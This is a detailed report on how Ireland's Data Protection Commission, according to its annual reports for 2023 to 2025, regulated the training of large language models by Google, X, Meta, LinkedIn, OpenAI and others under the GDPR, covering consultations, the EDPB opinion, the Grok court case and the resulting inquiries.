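# What the Irish Data Protection Commission's annual reports say about AI and large language models

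## The regulator, its annual reports and the law on AI training

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) is Ireland's independent privacy regulator and enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union (EU) law on personal data that came into force in May 2018. Many large technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the DPC supervises them for the whole EU. Several of these companies now build large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Some of that text comes from ordinary people's posts, comments and profiles. In its annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025, the DPC describes how it dealt with Google, X, Meta, LinkedIn, OpenAI and others over chatbots and the training of AI models.

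### An Irish regulator with a European job

Much of the work of the Data Protection Commission (DPC) is ordinary for a national regulator. Its *Annual Report 2024* lists its functions as handling complaints from individuals, investigating possible breaches of the law, explaining the rules to organisations and cooperating with its counterparts abroad. The Irish exchequer funds the DPC and receives the fines it imposes, so the DPC does not gain financially from a large penalty.

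A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with its lead supervisory authority, the regulator of the country where it has its main establishment. The DPC has this role for Meta, Google, TikTok, LinkedIn and X because their main EU establishments are in Ireland. Its case files therefore name Irish subsidiaries, such as Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and LinkedIn Ireland Unlimited Company, rather than their American parents.

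This arrangement is called the one-stop shop, a slightly misleading name because the lead authority does not decide alone. The Data Protection Commission (2024) described the process in the notes to a press release. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the "concerned" authorities, its peers in other countries with a stake in the matter. Any of them can reply with a relevant and reasoned objection. The lead authority must then either amend its draft to take account of the objection or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which settles it. The Board brings together the privacy regulators of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway so that they apply the GDPR consistently.

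According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), its 2023 decisions against Meta (over transfers of data to the United States) and TikTok (over children's data) both went to the Board for dispute resolution. In 2024, the DPC finished four large cross-border inquiries, and no other regulator objected.

All this applies to decisions at the end of an inquiry. Most of the AI work described in the annual reports took place earlier and less formally, in consultations with companies about products they had not yet launched. A consultation produces no draft decision for the other regulators to object to, so the DPC has to keep their support in other ways. When problems arose with Meta's training plans in 2024, the DPC called several "rapid response" meetings with the other regulators.

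### Why training a model falls under the GDPR

Personal data is any information that helps someone to know who a person is, according to a public guide that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) wrote with Ireland's other digital regulators and reprinted in its *Annual Report 2025*. The guide's examples range from names and photographs to the kinds of posts a person likes on social media.

Suppose a company runs a social network and wants to train an LLM on its adult users' public posts. The posts contain names, opinions, family news and a good deal about people who never joined the network. When the company copies the posts into a dataset, filters them and trains the model on them, it is "processing" personal data at every step, so the GDPR applies. The company is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data and is responsible for it. The GDPR applies even though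 users chose to publish the posts. Meta proposed to train on this kind of public content, and the DPC still treated the plan as one that needed a legal basis.

It is harder to say whether the GDPR applies to a finished model. In early 2024, European regulators had no common view on whether personal data used in training remained personal data inside the model, and the DPC put the question to the EDPB that September. If the data does remain personal, the GDPR governs running a model as well as training it.

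A controller needs a **legal basis**, one of the grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR, before it can use personal data. These grounds include consent and necessity for a contract. For AI training, Meta chose **legitimate interests**, under Article 6(1)(f). This ground allows a controller to use personal data without asking anyone's permission, so the conditions attached to it are especially important.

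The DPC spelled these out in its 2023 report in a case that had nothing to do with AI. A McDonald's franchisee in Limerick had put CCTV cameras in its restaurant restrooms. To rely on legitimate interests, the DPC explained, a controller should be able to show three things:

1. that it genuinely has an interest in what it is doing;
2. that the use of the data is necessary for its purpose;
3. that the effect on the people concerned is not disproportionate.

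The franchisee cited anti-social behaviour and the risk of slips and falls, but it could not produce comprehensive assessments or evidence of incidents. The DPC told it to switch off the cameras and delete the footage.

The first step looks easy for the social network, because a better language model is a plausible commercial interest. The second step, necessity, is harder, because the company would have to show that it couldn't use fewer posts, only recent ones, or posts without names attached. LinkedIn narrowed both the kinds of data and the time span it planned to use after the DPC raised concerns in 2025. The third step depends on what users could have expected when they wrote the posts, how sensitive the posts are and what the company does to protect people. A company can fail this test. In October 2024 the DPC found that LinkedIn could not validly rely on legitimate interests, consent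 or contract for its behavioural analysis and targeted advertising. LinkedIn has appealed.

People whose data a company uses on this basis have a **right to object**. In the example, a user fills in a form in the app to ask the company to leave their posts out of the training. A company relying on consent would have to wait for users to agree, but here it can go ahead unless they object. This explains why the DPC has spent so much effort on seemingly minor details such as whether the form works on a phone and how many weeks users have before training starts.

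The company would also write a **data protection impact assessment (DPIA)**, which a controller must complete before any high-risk use of people's data to assess the risks to them. The DPC expects a DPIA to address risks as well as list them. In July 2024 an Irish council consulted it about a community CCTV scheme, under the parallel EU rules for law enforcement. The council's DPIA correctly identified two risks, excessive surveillance of the public and the filming of people inside their homes. The council proposed to address these by considering public feedback, since the scheme was very popular locally. The DPC answered that public support does not waive an individual's rights, and recommended moving some cameras and reducing their number. By the same logic, a social network could not use its chatbot's popularity to address the risk of the model repeating a user's home address.

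Finally, some of the posts will contain **special category data**, such as data about health or data revealing racial or ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects more strictly. A company that collects posts in bulk will collect this data too unless it filters it out. A good case for relying on legitimate interests is not enough to justify processing it. After the EDPB issued its opinion on AI models in December 2024, the DPC wrote to several companies to remind them that the opinion did not cover special category data and that they still had to deal with it.

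### From consultation to court order

The DPC's mildest tool is the **supervision engagement**, its term for a consultation or exchange with an organisation outside a formal inquiry. Typically, a company tells the DPC about a planned product and sends its DPIA and other documents. The DPC reads them, asks questions and makes recommendations, and the company changes its plans or postpones the launch, as Google did with its chatbot Bard in 2023. Companies do not have to follow the recommendations, but they have a reason to, since the DPC can move to enforcement if it thinks a company is infringing the law or is likely to. The method is weak when a company refuses, as X did in July 2024 when the DPC asked it to stop training its AI tool Grok on users' data.

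When a company consults the DPC and then launches, the launch is evidence that the DPC chose not to intervene at that moment. It doesn't establish that the training was lawful, and the DPC can still investigate later. Des Hogan, the DPC's chairperson, wrote in the foreword to the 2024 report that engagement can reduce risks "without giving carte blanche or advance approval of plans to any organisation". In the 2025 report, the DPC stated that it "has not approved or found compliant" the use of personal data for AI training by LinkedIn or by Meta. It added that LinkedIn's changes had addressed its concerns well enough that it saw no need for further intervention at present.

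A **statutory inquiry** is the DPC's formal way to establish whether someone has broken the law. The DPC can open one under section 110 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, either in response to a complaint or on its own initiative. The company can respond to the proposed findings, and in a cross-border case the draft decision then goes through the one-stop shop. The DPC can then issue a reprimand, order the company to change or suspend what it does with the data, and impose a fine, which an Irish court must confirm before the DPC can collect it. The DPC has announced inquiries into AI training by Google, in 2024, and X, in 2025.

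The DPC's inquiries are slow. Meta notified it of data breaches in September 2018, and it issued its final decisions in December 2024, as the Data Protection Commission (2025) noted when it launched its 2024 report. A company can train and retire several generations of models in that time. Appeals add further delay. In November 2025 the Irish High Court suspended, on conditions, the DPC's orders against TikTok over data transfers to China, pending TikTok's appeal.

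When the DPC sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, it can make a **Section 134 application** under the same 2018 Act, asking the High Court to order a controller to suspend, restrict or stop a use of personal data. The DPC does not have to complete an inquiry first, so this is the quickest way to halt a training run, but it does not lead to a fine or a finding that the company broke the GDPR. The DPC first used the power in August 2024, against X over Grok.

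### The three reports

The DPC writes an annual report on each calendar year and publishes it around the middle of the next. It published the 2023 report on 29 May 2024, the 2024 report on 19 June 2025 and the 2025 report on 30 June 2026. In the press release for the 2025 report, the Data Protection Commission (2026) again put AI among the year's main challenges.

Hogan signed all three forewords, but the first report covers 2023, when Helen Dixon was sole commissioner. She left in early 2024 after two five-year terms. Hogan and Dale Sunderland took office in February 2024, and Niamh Sweeney joined them as a third commissioner in October 2025.

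The annual reports are the DPC's accounts of its own conduct. They are a first-hand source on what it asked for and when, but a weaker guide to how well the companies' changes worked, because the entries on AI products give the DPC's summaries of the companies' documents and promises, with little of the underlying material.

The annual reports' coverage of AI changed quickly. The foreword to the 2023 report (pp. 4–7) covers fines, CCTV and data protection officers but does not mention AI, and the glossary has no entry for it. The supervision chapter has one AI entry, on Bard (p. 73). It has no entry on the tool that became Grok, which X had told the DPC about in July 2023. The DPC gave its account of that exchange a year later.

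By the 2024 report, "AI" appears in the glossary and in the first sentence of the foreword, where Hogan remarks on how much public interest the DPC's regulation of model training had attracted. Six of the fourteen items in the report's timeline of the year concern AI. Most of the detail is on pp. 84–87, which have entries on the games company Riot Games, X, Meta and the request to the EDPB. The litigation chapter also covers the court case against X (p. 68).

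The 2025 report also opens with AI, but as a tool for preparing complaints. Hogan begins with a steep rise in complaints, many from people who had used AI tools to prepare them, and turns to the training of models later in the foreword. The DPC warns elsewhere (p. 20) that such tools often produce inaccurate or invalid requests. The supervision chapter (pp. 82–86) covers training by LinkedIn and Meta, as well as other kinds of product: facial recognition that Meta uses to catch scam advertisements with celebrities' faces, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and a customer-service chatbot at the online marketplace Etsy. AI also has a smaller place in a review of supermarkets that were introducing it to process images (p. 80) and in the DPC's international work, which included a workshop on auditing AI models and joint resolutions with foreign regulators (pp.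 101–106). AI is less prominent in the timeline, though that is a crude measure. Only two of the eighteen items are about AI: a joint declaration with four other regulators and the opening of the inquiry into X.

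## Google, OpenAI and the search for a common European position

### Bard's delayed launch

Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023. In late May it told the DPC that it would release Bard in the EU by mid-June, which gave the DPC two or three weeks to examine an unfamiliar kind of product. The DPC writes in its 2023 report (p. 73) that it was concerned about the extent of Google's assessments and about information missing from the documents. Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner, told the news site Politico in mid-June that the DPC had received neither a detailed briefing nor a DPIA. Both accounts can be true if the documents arrived after Doyle spoke. Google postponed the launch and released Bard in the EU on 13 July.

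The DPC lists four changes that Google made before the launch:

- notices inside Bard, shown where they were relevant;
- updates to the Bard privacy notice on the web;
- a more prominent warning;
- more educational material about Bard and the technology behind it.

All four changes concern what Google tells Bard's users, and none affects the data on which Google trained the underlying model. Someone whose blog post went into that data might never open Bard and so never see the new warning. The DPC introduces its list with "including", so Google may have made other changes, but the annual report gives no sign that the discussion covered training data.

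A consultation can change a product as well as its notices. In the same chapter (p. 75), the DPC describes its talks with Meta about the camera glasses Meta makes with Ray-Ban. The DPC worried that bystanders would not realise they were being filmed. Meta more than doubled the size of the recording light and made it blink, which protected people who had never agreed to Meta's terms. The Bard entry mentions no similar protection for people whose data Google used in training.

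Google also promised to review its risk assessments again, supply updated documents and report on its progress towards complying with the GDPR. The DPC then recommended further changes to what Google told users and how long it kept their data. The DPC was still working through the "voluminous and evolving documentation" when it wrote the entry, so Europeans used Bard for months before the DPC finished its assessment.

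It is hard for outsiders to check any of this, because the DPC's supervisory work is exempt from Irish freedom of information requests (2023 report, p. 91). A journalist therefore cannot use such a request to obtain Google's assessments or the DPC's comments on them. Other European regulators saw more, because in 2023 the DPC sent them about 100 written updates on forthcoming launches by internet platforms and asked them to point out any data protection concerns (pp. 84–85). The DPC names Bard and Meta's social network Threads as examples, but does not record what the other regulators said about either.

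### The inquiry into PaLM 2

Bard was a product that ran on the language model PaLM 2. Google unveiled PaLM 2 on 10 May 2023 and announced the same day that Bard had moved to it from an older model. Google had therefore already trained the model when it notified the DPC of the European launch a few weeks later. The DPC could still influence what Bard's users would read, but not how Google had chosen and filtered the training data.

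On 12 September 2024, the DPC announced a statutory inquiry into Google Ireland Limited. It is examining whether Google complied with any obligation it had to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using the personal data of people in the EU and the wider European Economic Area (EEA) to develop PaLM 2. A DPIA is required only when a use of data is likely to create a high risk for people. To find against Google, the DPC would therefore have to conclude that training PaLM 2 was likely to create such a risk and that Google did not carry out an adequate DPIA beforehand.

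This is a narrow question, and Google could lose without a ruling on whether it had a legal basis for the training. A failure to carry out a DPIA falls into the GDPR's lower band of fines, with a maximum of €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company of Google's size, 2% is still several billion euros. A narrow question should also be easier to answer, since much of the evidence will be documents and their dates. A proper DPIA has to describe what the company planned to do with the data and why it needed it, so the inquiry lets the DPC examine the training without having to rule on all of it.

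The DPC's 2024 report gives little detail about the inquiry in its opening pages. The foreword puts "AI model training" in brackets after Google's name (p. 6), and the timeline has one line about an inquiry into a "Google AI Model" (p. 9). Neither names PaLM 2 or mentions the DPIA. The foreword attributes the year's new inquiries, which also covered Ireland's health service and the airline Ryanair, to the DPC's own concerns and to complaints, but it does not specify which prompted the Google inquiry.

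Because the annual report gives so little detail, summaries of it can easily mislead. Mondaq's *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2024* lists Google with Twitter and Meta among the cases in which the DPC found deficiencies in companies' plans to train AI models. The annual report's foreword names no companies when it mentions these deficiencies. The PaLM 2 inquiry concerns a model that Google had finished and released more than a year before the inquiry began, and the DPC has not announced any finding of a deficiency.

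The inquiry produced no decision in 2025, judging by the opening chapters of the 2025 report. The timeline (pp. 4–5) records final decisions on TikTok, the Department of Social Protection, a Dublin education board and the University of Limerick. The DPC's fines for the year totalled €530,773,000, including €530 million for TikTok, so Google cannot have received a large fine.

The DPC's other inquiries into Google suggest that its PaLM 2 inquiry could take years. It opened one into Google's use of location data in February 2020 and sent a draft decision to the other regulators in August 2023. They were still considering it at the end of that year. In January 2024 Google went to the Irish High Court to challenge the DPC's decision to open another inquiry, into the consent that people give when they create a Google account. Google began to replace PaLM 2 in its Bard chatbot with its Gemini models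 in December 2023 and renamed the chatbot Gemini two months later. By the time the DPC opened its inquiry into PaLM 2, Google's main chatbot no longer ran on that model. A decision could still matter for later models, because it would show what the DPC expects a company to document before it starts training.

### What the reports say about OpenAI

The DPC's 2023 report does not name OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and mentions ChatGPT only once, in its entry on Bard. That entry lists the EDPB's "ChatGPT Taskforce" as one of the places where the DPC exchanged information with other regulators in the hope of reaching a consensus on generative AI.

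This is because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU in 2023, so the one-stop shop did not apply to it and it had no lead regulator. Any national authority could act alone, and at the end of March 2023 the Italian one ordered OpenAI to stop using the data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. The EDPB set up the taskforce in April so that the national authorities could coordinate their investigations, and the DPC was one of its many members.

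The DPC became OpenAI's lead supervisory authority on 15 February 2024, when OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became responsible for the data of users in the EEA. The other authorities kept their investigations into what OpenAI had done before then. The Italian authority closed its case in December 2024 with a fine, which OpenAI said it would appeal, and sent the file to the DPC in case any of the infringements had continued.

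The EDPB published the taskforce's report on 23 May 2024, as William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT And The EDPB* (2024) notes. The investigations were still open, so the taskforce gave only preliminary views. It divided OpenAI's work into stages, from collecting text on the web, through filtering and training, to users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training. The taskforce did not rule this out, but it wrote that safeguards could tip the balance in a company's favour, such as excluding public social media profiles or deleting or anonymising personal data before training.

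The taskforce was stricter on several other points. Health data, for example, does not lose its special protection merely because anyone can read it online. A company cannot use its terms and conditions to make users responsible for the personal data they type into a chatbot. Warning people that ChatGPT may be wrong helps with transparency, but the GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate, and the taskforce wrote that OpenAI's measures were not enough to meet that requirement. The taskforce added that a company cannot excuse a breach by arguing that compliance is technically impossible.

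The DPC's annual reports contain none of this detail about OpenAI. The supervision chapter of the 2024 report has no entry on the company, although the DPC was its lead authority for most of that year. But in a 2024 press interview, Dale Sunderland listed OpenAI among the companies that were consulting the DPC. In the foreword, Hogan writes only that the DPC "engaged intensively" with a range of companies developing LLMs (p. 4). OpenAI was presumably one of them, but this cannot be confirmed from the annual report alone.

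OpenAI's entry in the 2025 report is about ChatGPT Agent. The DPC's 2024 questions to OpenAI about its training data are still not public, nor are any changes OpenAI made as a result. The supervision entries can't be taken as a complete list of the companies that the DPC was dealing with.

### Why the DPC went to the Board

By early 2024 the DPC was advising several companies on training plans, although European regulators had not agreed on whether a trained model contains personal data. A language model is a very large set of numbers, which the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. It has no file for each person. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that storing such a model is not processing personal data, because the text remains only as fragments and statistical relationships. But people can sometimes get a model to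 reproduce passages of its training text that contain names and contact details, which is a problem for this view.

If a finished model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not govern storing or copying it, and nobody can demand that a company erase their data from it. A business could also buy a model from a developer that had broken the law in training it and use it with little legal risk. If the model does contain personal data, each company that runs it needs its own legal basis.

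Article 64(2) of the GDPR allows a national authority to ask the Board for an opinion on any matter of general application, without a case against anyone. The DPC used it for the first time in September 2024. In the 2024 report (p. 4), Hogan says the reasons were greater clarity and a "level playing field" for industry. The DPC could instead have put its own view into a draft decision, but an objection from another regulator could then have brought the dispute to the Board several years later, tied to one company's facts.

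In its request, the DPC asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, and how a company could prove that its model does. It also asked how a company can justify relying on legitimate interests, both when it develops a model and when it uses one, and what happens to a model if its developer trained it unlawfully. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2024 Annual Report* describes the request more narrowly, as one about the lawful basis for training.

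The Board took 14 weeks, the most the GDPR allows for such an opinion (eight weeks, plus six if the subject is complex). It heard from companies, researchers and campaign groups at an event in November and adopted *Opinion 28/2024* on 17 December.

### What the Board answered

The Board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or that a user could obtain such data through ordinary prompts, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

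If a model's training text included a local newspaper's story about a woman's bankruptcy, the developer would need to do more than assert that the model is only numbers. It would need to show what it did to keep such details out and how well the model resisted known attacks. In one kind of attack, someone tries to make the model repeat its training text word for word. In another, called membership inference, someone tries to find out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. If the regulator cannot confirm from the developer's documents that the model is anonymous, it can find that the developer has failed to meet its duty to demonstrate compliance. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, which is very different from the Hamburg position.

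The Board was more accommodating about legitimate interests, accepting that a company can rely on them to develop and use a model. It gave a chatbot that assists users as an example. The company still has to pass the usual test, and a post being public does not settle whether people's rights override the company's interests. The person who wrote the post may not have expected a company to train a model on it, or may not even know that it is online. The Board suggested measures that could help a company's case, such as replacing names with invented ones, respecting websites' instructions not to collect their text, or leaving a reasonable interval between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object.

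Whether unlawful training makes the later use of a model unlawful depends on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data. If it does and the same company uses it, the original breach may make that use unlawful too. If another company takes the model over, it should check how the developer trained it, including whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach does not make that operation unlawful.

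That last answer seems to let a company train a model unlawfully, clean it up afterwards and keep the benefit, but the Board says the training remains punishable. Regulators can fine the company and order it to delete the unlawful data or, in some cases, the model itself. It is unclear whether they would ever order the deletion of a model that cost hundreds of millions of euros to train.

The Board also left out several subjects, including special category data, automated decision-making and DPIAs. The DPC sent follow-up letters to companies because the opinion did not cover special category data. Because the opinion also omits DPIAs, it does not directly help the DPC with the question in its PaLM 2 inquiry, which the DPC opened in the same month that it requested the opinion.

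A more general criticism is that the opinion settles too little. It gives companies a list of factors for judging whether a model is anonymous or can be trained on public posts, but says the answer depends on the case. Two regulators could apply the same list to the same model and reach different results. The Board explains in the opinion that AI models vary widely and change quickly, so it could offer only general guidance for assessing each case. That defence is partly fair, because the procedure exists for general questions and not for rulings on particular products. The opinion also has some force, because the matter can go to the Board for a binding decision if a national authority does not follow it.

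The opinion narrowed the disagreement. After December 2024 a regulator could no longer easily argue that legitimate interests can never be a legal basis for AI training, or that a model is anonymous by its nature. The opinion was much less useful for predicting whether a company's particular plan would pass, so the DPC still had to judge plans one at a time. In the foreword to the 2025 report (p. 2), Hogan describes the year's work on AI training as following on from the opinion, in close cooperation with the other European authorities.

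In November 2025 the European Commission proposed going further than the regulators had, by amending the GDPR to say that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to conditions.

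## X, Meta and Riot Games: training AI on users' data

The EDPB's opinion came too late for the two disputes that brought the DPC's work on AI to public attention. In the summer of 2024, X was already training its AI tool Grok on Europeans' posts, and Meta was about to train its models on posts from Facebook and Instagram. Neither company planned to ask users for consent. The DPC took X to court and persuaded Meta to delay its training.

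### X starts before its safeguards are ready

In July 2023, X told the DPC about a tool it was developing with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to improve search on the platform. This tool became Grok. The supervision chapter of the DPC's 2023 annual report does not mention the project.

In December 2023, X sent the Data Protection Commission (DPC) two documents to support a plan to train future versions of Grok on its users' data: a data protection impact assessment and a legitimate interests assessment, X's written case for relying on legitimate interests as its legal basis. The DPC's 2024 report (p. 85) describes a long exchange about these documents. The DPC was concerned about how much X would tell its users and about the special category data their posts might contain. X's own documents listed safeguards it should put in place before training, including clear information for users and a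 way to opt out.

In July 2024 the DPC learned that X had started training without finishing these safeguards. It asked X to stop immediately, and X declined. X had identified the safeguards itself, so it could hardly argue that the DPC was inventing requirements. Many users found out about the training only in late July, when they noticed a setting that allowed X to use their posts for Grok unless they switched it off.

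On 8 August the DPC applied to the High Court under section 134, which lets it seek urgent orders, to prohibit X from training Grok on the public posts of its EU and EEA users. (The litigation chapter, p. 68, gives 8 August in the text but 6 August in the table, probably because the case came before the judge more than once that week.) Judge Leonie Reynolds accepted that the matter was urgent. X publicly called the proposed order "unwarranted" and "overbroad", but it gave the court formal promises, or undertakings, to suspend its use of some of the data.

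These undertakings were narrower than the prohibition the DPC had asked for. They applied only to posts that X had collected while the safeguards were missing (7 May to 1 August 2024, according to the DPC's press release at the time). They did not stop X from training on posts it collected later, once the information and the opt-out were in place. The 2024 report's timeline (p. 8) can easily mislead because it says X agreed to suspend its processing of personal data for training Grok, without mentioning any limit.

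X then deleted the datasets containing the posts. On 4 September the court struck out the case after X agreed to keep to its undertakings permanently. The DPC had stopped the use of the data in a few days and ended the case in under a month, which is very fast compared with its inquiries. But the court did not rule on whether the training was lawful, and X paid no fine. The DPC does not say whether X or xAI had already trained a model on the posts, and deleting the datasets would not remove what a model had already learned from them.

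The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, lodged complaints in nine EU countries, arguing that X needed its users' consent, according to heise online's *Suspected GDPR violations*. It also complained that the DPC again seemed unwilling to enforce the GDPR fully. The court documents were not public, but Schrems understood from the hearing that the DPC was objecting to the missing safeguards and X's lack of cooperation, not questioning the legality of the training itself. The annual report the DPC later published supports his reading, since it attributes the urgency to the missing safeguards and X's refusal to pause and mentions no doubt about X's legal basis.

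The DPC received other complaints about the training too. It writes only that these "fell to be considered under standard complaint handling procedures".

### Meta's plan and the June 2024 pause

In March 2024, Meta told the DPC that it would rely on legitimate interests to train AI models on its users' data. The DPC raised several concerns, and Meta changed its plan (2024 report, p. 86). It would notify users directly, publish more material about generative AI, explain the right to object and give people a practical way to use it. It would also wait at least four weeks after notifying users before training began.

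The four weeks were important because objecting works best before training, when Meta can still leave a user's posts out of the dataset. After training, Meta can leave them out of the next dataset, but it has no easy way to remove them from the existing model.

Meta announced the change to its privacy policy in May, and the DPC started receiving reports of faults almost immediately. People in some countries could not open the objection form, and nobody could object in the mobile app. Some users who completed the form got an error message or never learned whether Meta had accepted their objection. These faults undermined the legal case for the plan, which depended on a working right to object. They also show the limits of reviewing documents before a launch, because the DPC had obtained a promise of a practical way to object but learned of the faults only after the public tried to use the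 form.

In early June, noyb filed complaints in eleven European countries and asked the regulators to use the GDPR's urgency procedure. It argued that Meta wanted to use many years of posts for a purpose it described only as "AI technology", and that Meta should have asked users first instead of making them object. noyb also pointed to reports that the DPC had agreed to the plan. The DPC's account describes no such agreement, but according to that account, the DPC had discussed the plan with Meta for about two months. All the changes it lists from that period concern information and objections.

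The DPC asked Meta to pause in June, and on 14 June Meta announced that it would, twelve days before its new policy was due to take effect. Meta said it was disappointed, especially since regulators had known about its plans since March and it had taken their feedback into account. Its complaint about the timing was reasonable, because the DPC could have questioned the legal basis in March, and by June Meta had already notified its users.

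According to the DPC, the pause was meant to give it and the other European regulators time to evaluate whether legitimate interests was a correct legal basis for the training. The DPC adds that, because of the pause, Meta used no EU or EEA user data for the training. Meta therefore had no dataset to delete and no model to retrain, which made its pause a cleaner outcome than X's undertakings, though a less binding one. X would have been in contempt of court if it had broken its undertakings, while Meta could have restarted at any time, leaving the DPC to respond.

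### Riot Games changes a voice-recording tool

In June 2024, Riot Games, an American developer, told the DPC about a tool called Riot Voice Evaluation for the online shooting game *VALORANT* (2024 report, p. 84). The tool would record the game's existing voice chat so that Riot could investigate abuse, at first only when someone reported a player. Riot later planned to have an AI system assess the recordings, and to use snippets of them to improve that system.

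The DPC recommended that Riot explain the tool and its use of AI more clearly and give players an easy way to object before the launch. It also found that Riot planned in its internal documents to keep different kinds of data for periods ranging from 24 hours to two years, but that players could not have worked this out from the privacy notice.

Riot made significant changes to its plans, improved the information for players and developed an opt-out. It also said that the initial launch would involve no LLM training on EU and EEA users' data, which is more than the DPC reports asking for. But Riot said nothing about later stages, and a system that detects abuse in speech need not be an LLM, so Riot could perhaps have kept its promise while using the recordings to improve another kind of model.

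Like OpenAI in 2023, Riot had no establishment in the EU, so the DPC was not its lead authority. Riot also had less at stake than X or Meta, because it could launch a tool for investigating abuse without training a language model, whereas the other two companies' aim was to train one.

### Meta returns to training

Meta sent the DPC updated documents in February 2025, two months after the EDPB's opinion. It announced in April that it would go ahead, and it began training on Europeans' public posts on 27 May. In the 2025 report (p. 84), the Data Protection Commission credits its own recommendations for several improvements:

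- clearer notices, with notifications to all users in both 2024 and 2025;
- a simpler objection form that works in the apps and in every European country;
- a longer notice period, with information on how to make all published posts private at once and so keep them out of the training;
- better protective measures, including de-identification of the data, filters on the datasets and filters on what the model can produce.

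The first three measures repair or extend what Meta had promised in 2024. The filters and de-identification are more significant because they can help people who never see a notice. If a woman has no Facebook account but her sister writes publicly there about the woman's illness, a better form in the app is of little use to her, but a filter might remove her name before training or stop the model from repeating it. The DPC gives no figures on how often Meta's filters succeed, so we can't tell from its account how much they protect her.

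The DPC also required Meta to report on whether its safeguards are appropriate. In a May 2025 statement, the DPC said it expected the report that October. In its annual report, published in June 2026, the DPC says Meta's report is due once the company has completed a training run with European data, so the deadline depends partly on Meta's own schedule. LinkedIn has to submit its report within five months of starting.

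How informative these reports are depends on what the company includes. In August 2025, Meta delivered one on the facial recognition it uses against scam advertisements, and the DPC shared it with its EDPB colleagues. The only result the DPC makes public is Meta's statement that public figures and their teams had given positive feedback (p. 85), which doesn't measure how accurately the system recognises faces.

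The DPC said that LinkedIn's changes had "sufficiently addressed" its concerns. Its entry on Meta's training has no similar statement and ends with a warning that the DPC will use further powers if necessary. The difference could be a drafting accident, but the reports don't establish that the DPC was equally content with both companies.

noyb sent Meta a formal demand to stop in May 2025 and threatened a collective lawsuit. Its best argument was about necessity. Other AI companies had built models at least as good as Meta's without access to a social network's data, so noyb argued that Meta could not claim to need everyone's posts. Meta's answer was that its models had to learn European languages, cultures and humour from the people who use its products. That is a reason to train on some European posts, but it is less clearly a reason to include all the public posts of every adult who fails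 to object.

The German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's AI training, and the court refused on 23 May. After a summary examination, it concluded that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. It noted that its view agreed with the DPC's, which had announced no action against Meta. The DPC insists that it does not approve companies' plans, but its decision not to intervene helped Meta in court.

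### The inquiries into Grok

On 11 April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced a statutory inquiry into whether X lawfully processed public posts by EU and EEA users to train the Grok models. The 2024 court case left this question open. The inquiry is much broader than the one into Google's PaLM 2, which concerns a DPIA. It also covers transparency and purpose limitation, the rule that a company must not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. For example, someone who posted about a football match in 2015 did so for other people to read, and X will have to explain why training a chatbot is compatible with that purpose.

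Breaches of the GDPR's basic principles also fall into its upper band of fines, with a maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The inquiry covers only the data that X's Irish company controlled. The company changed its name from Twitter International Unlimited Company to X Internet Unlimited Company on 1 April 2025, days after xAI took over X. heise online suggests that one aim of the takeover was to make it legally simpler to train Grok on users' data. But a change of ownership does not by itself provide a legal basis for training an AI model on posts that users gave to a social network.

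By the end of 2025, X had answered several rounds of questions and the DPC was still gathering information (2025 report, p. 47). According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026), users discovered in January 2026 that Grok could turn ordinary photos from the internet into sexualised images of real people, reportedly including minors. The DPC announced a second inquiry into Grok on 17 February 2026, after several weeks of talks with X (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

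This second inquiry is about what Grok produces and X publishes, not about the posts used in training. The DPC is examining whether X had a legal basis, built data protection into the product's design and carried out a proper DPIA. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that the European Commission had already opened its own investigation into Grok in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The DPC has not announced a decision in either of its Grok inquiries.

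A third problem arose in November 2026 over Grok Bot, X's AI agent. X had trained AI models on information the agent gathered about other people, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which summarises a report by Politico. The DPC called this a serious concern and asked X to stop. This time X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, and the DPC did not have to go to court.

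### Safeguards and the question of legality

noyb's claim that companies need consent for AI training lost ground in December 2024, when the EDPB accepted that they can rely on legitimate interests. Its criticism of the DPC does not depend on that claim. Even if legitimate interests can justify training in principle, somebody still has to decide whether X's training or Meta's meets the conditions.

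On this point, noyb was right about 2024. The DPC's case against X was about missing safeguards. The criticism is stronger for Meta, because the DPC says it asked for the pause so that regulators could evaluate the legal basis. The EDPB then answered the general question, Meta improved its safeguards and the training went ahead. The DPC never published a conclusion on whether Meta passed the test.

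The DPC defends consultation as a way to reduce harm quickly, leaving findings of illegality to inquiries. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision as a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" for influencing products before companies start to use the data. Meta's case gives this defence considerable support. The company's European training started almost a year late, with a working objection form and filters that the DPC had not reported in 2024. A full inquiry would probably have taken several years, and opening one would not by itself have stopped the training in the meantime.

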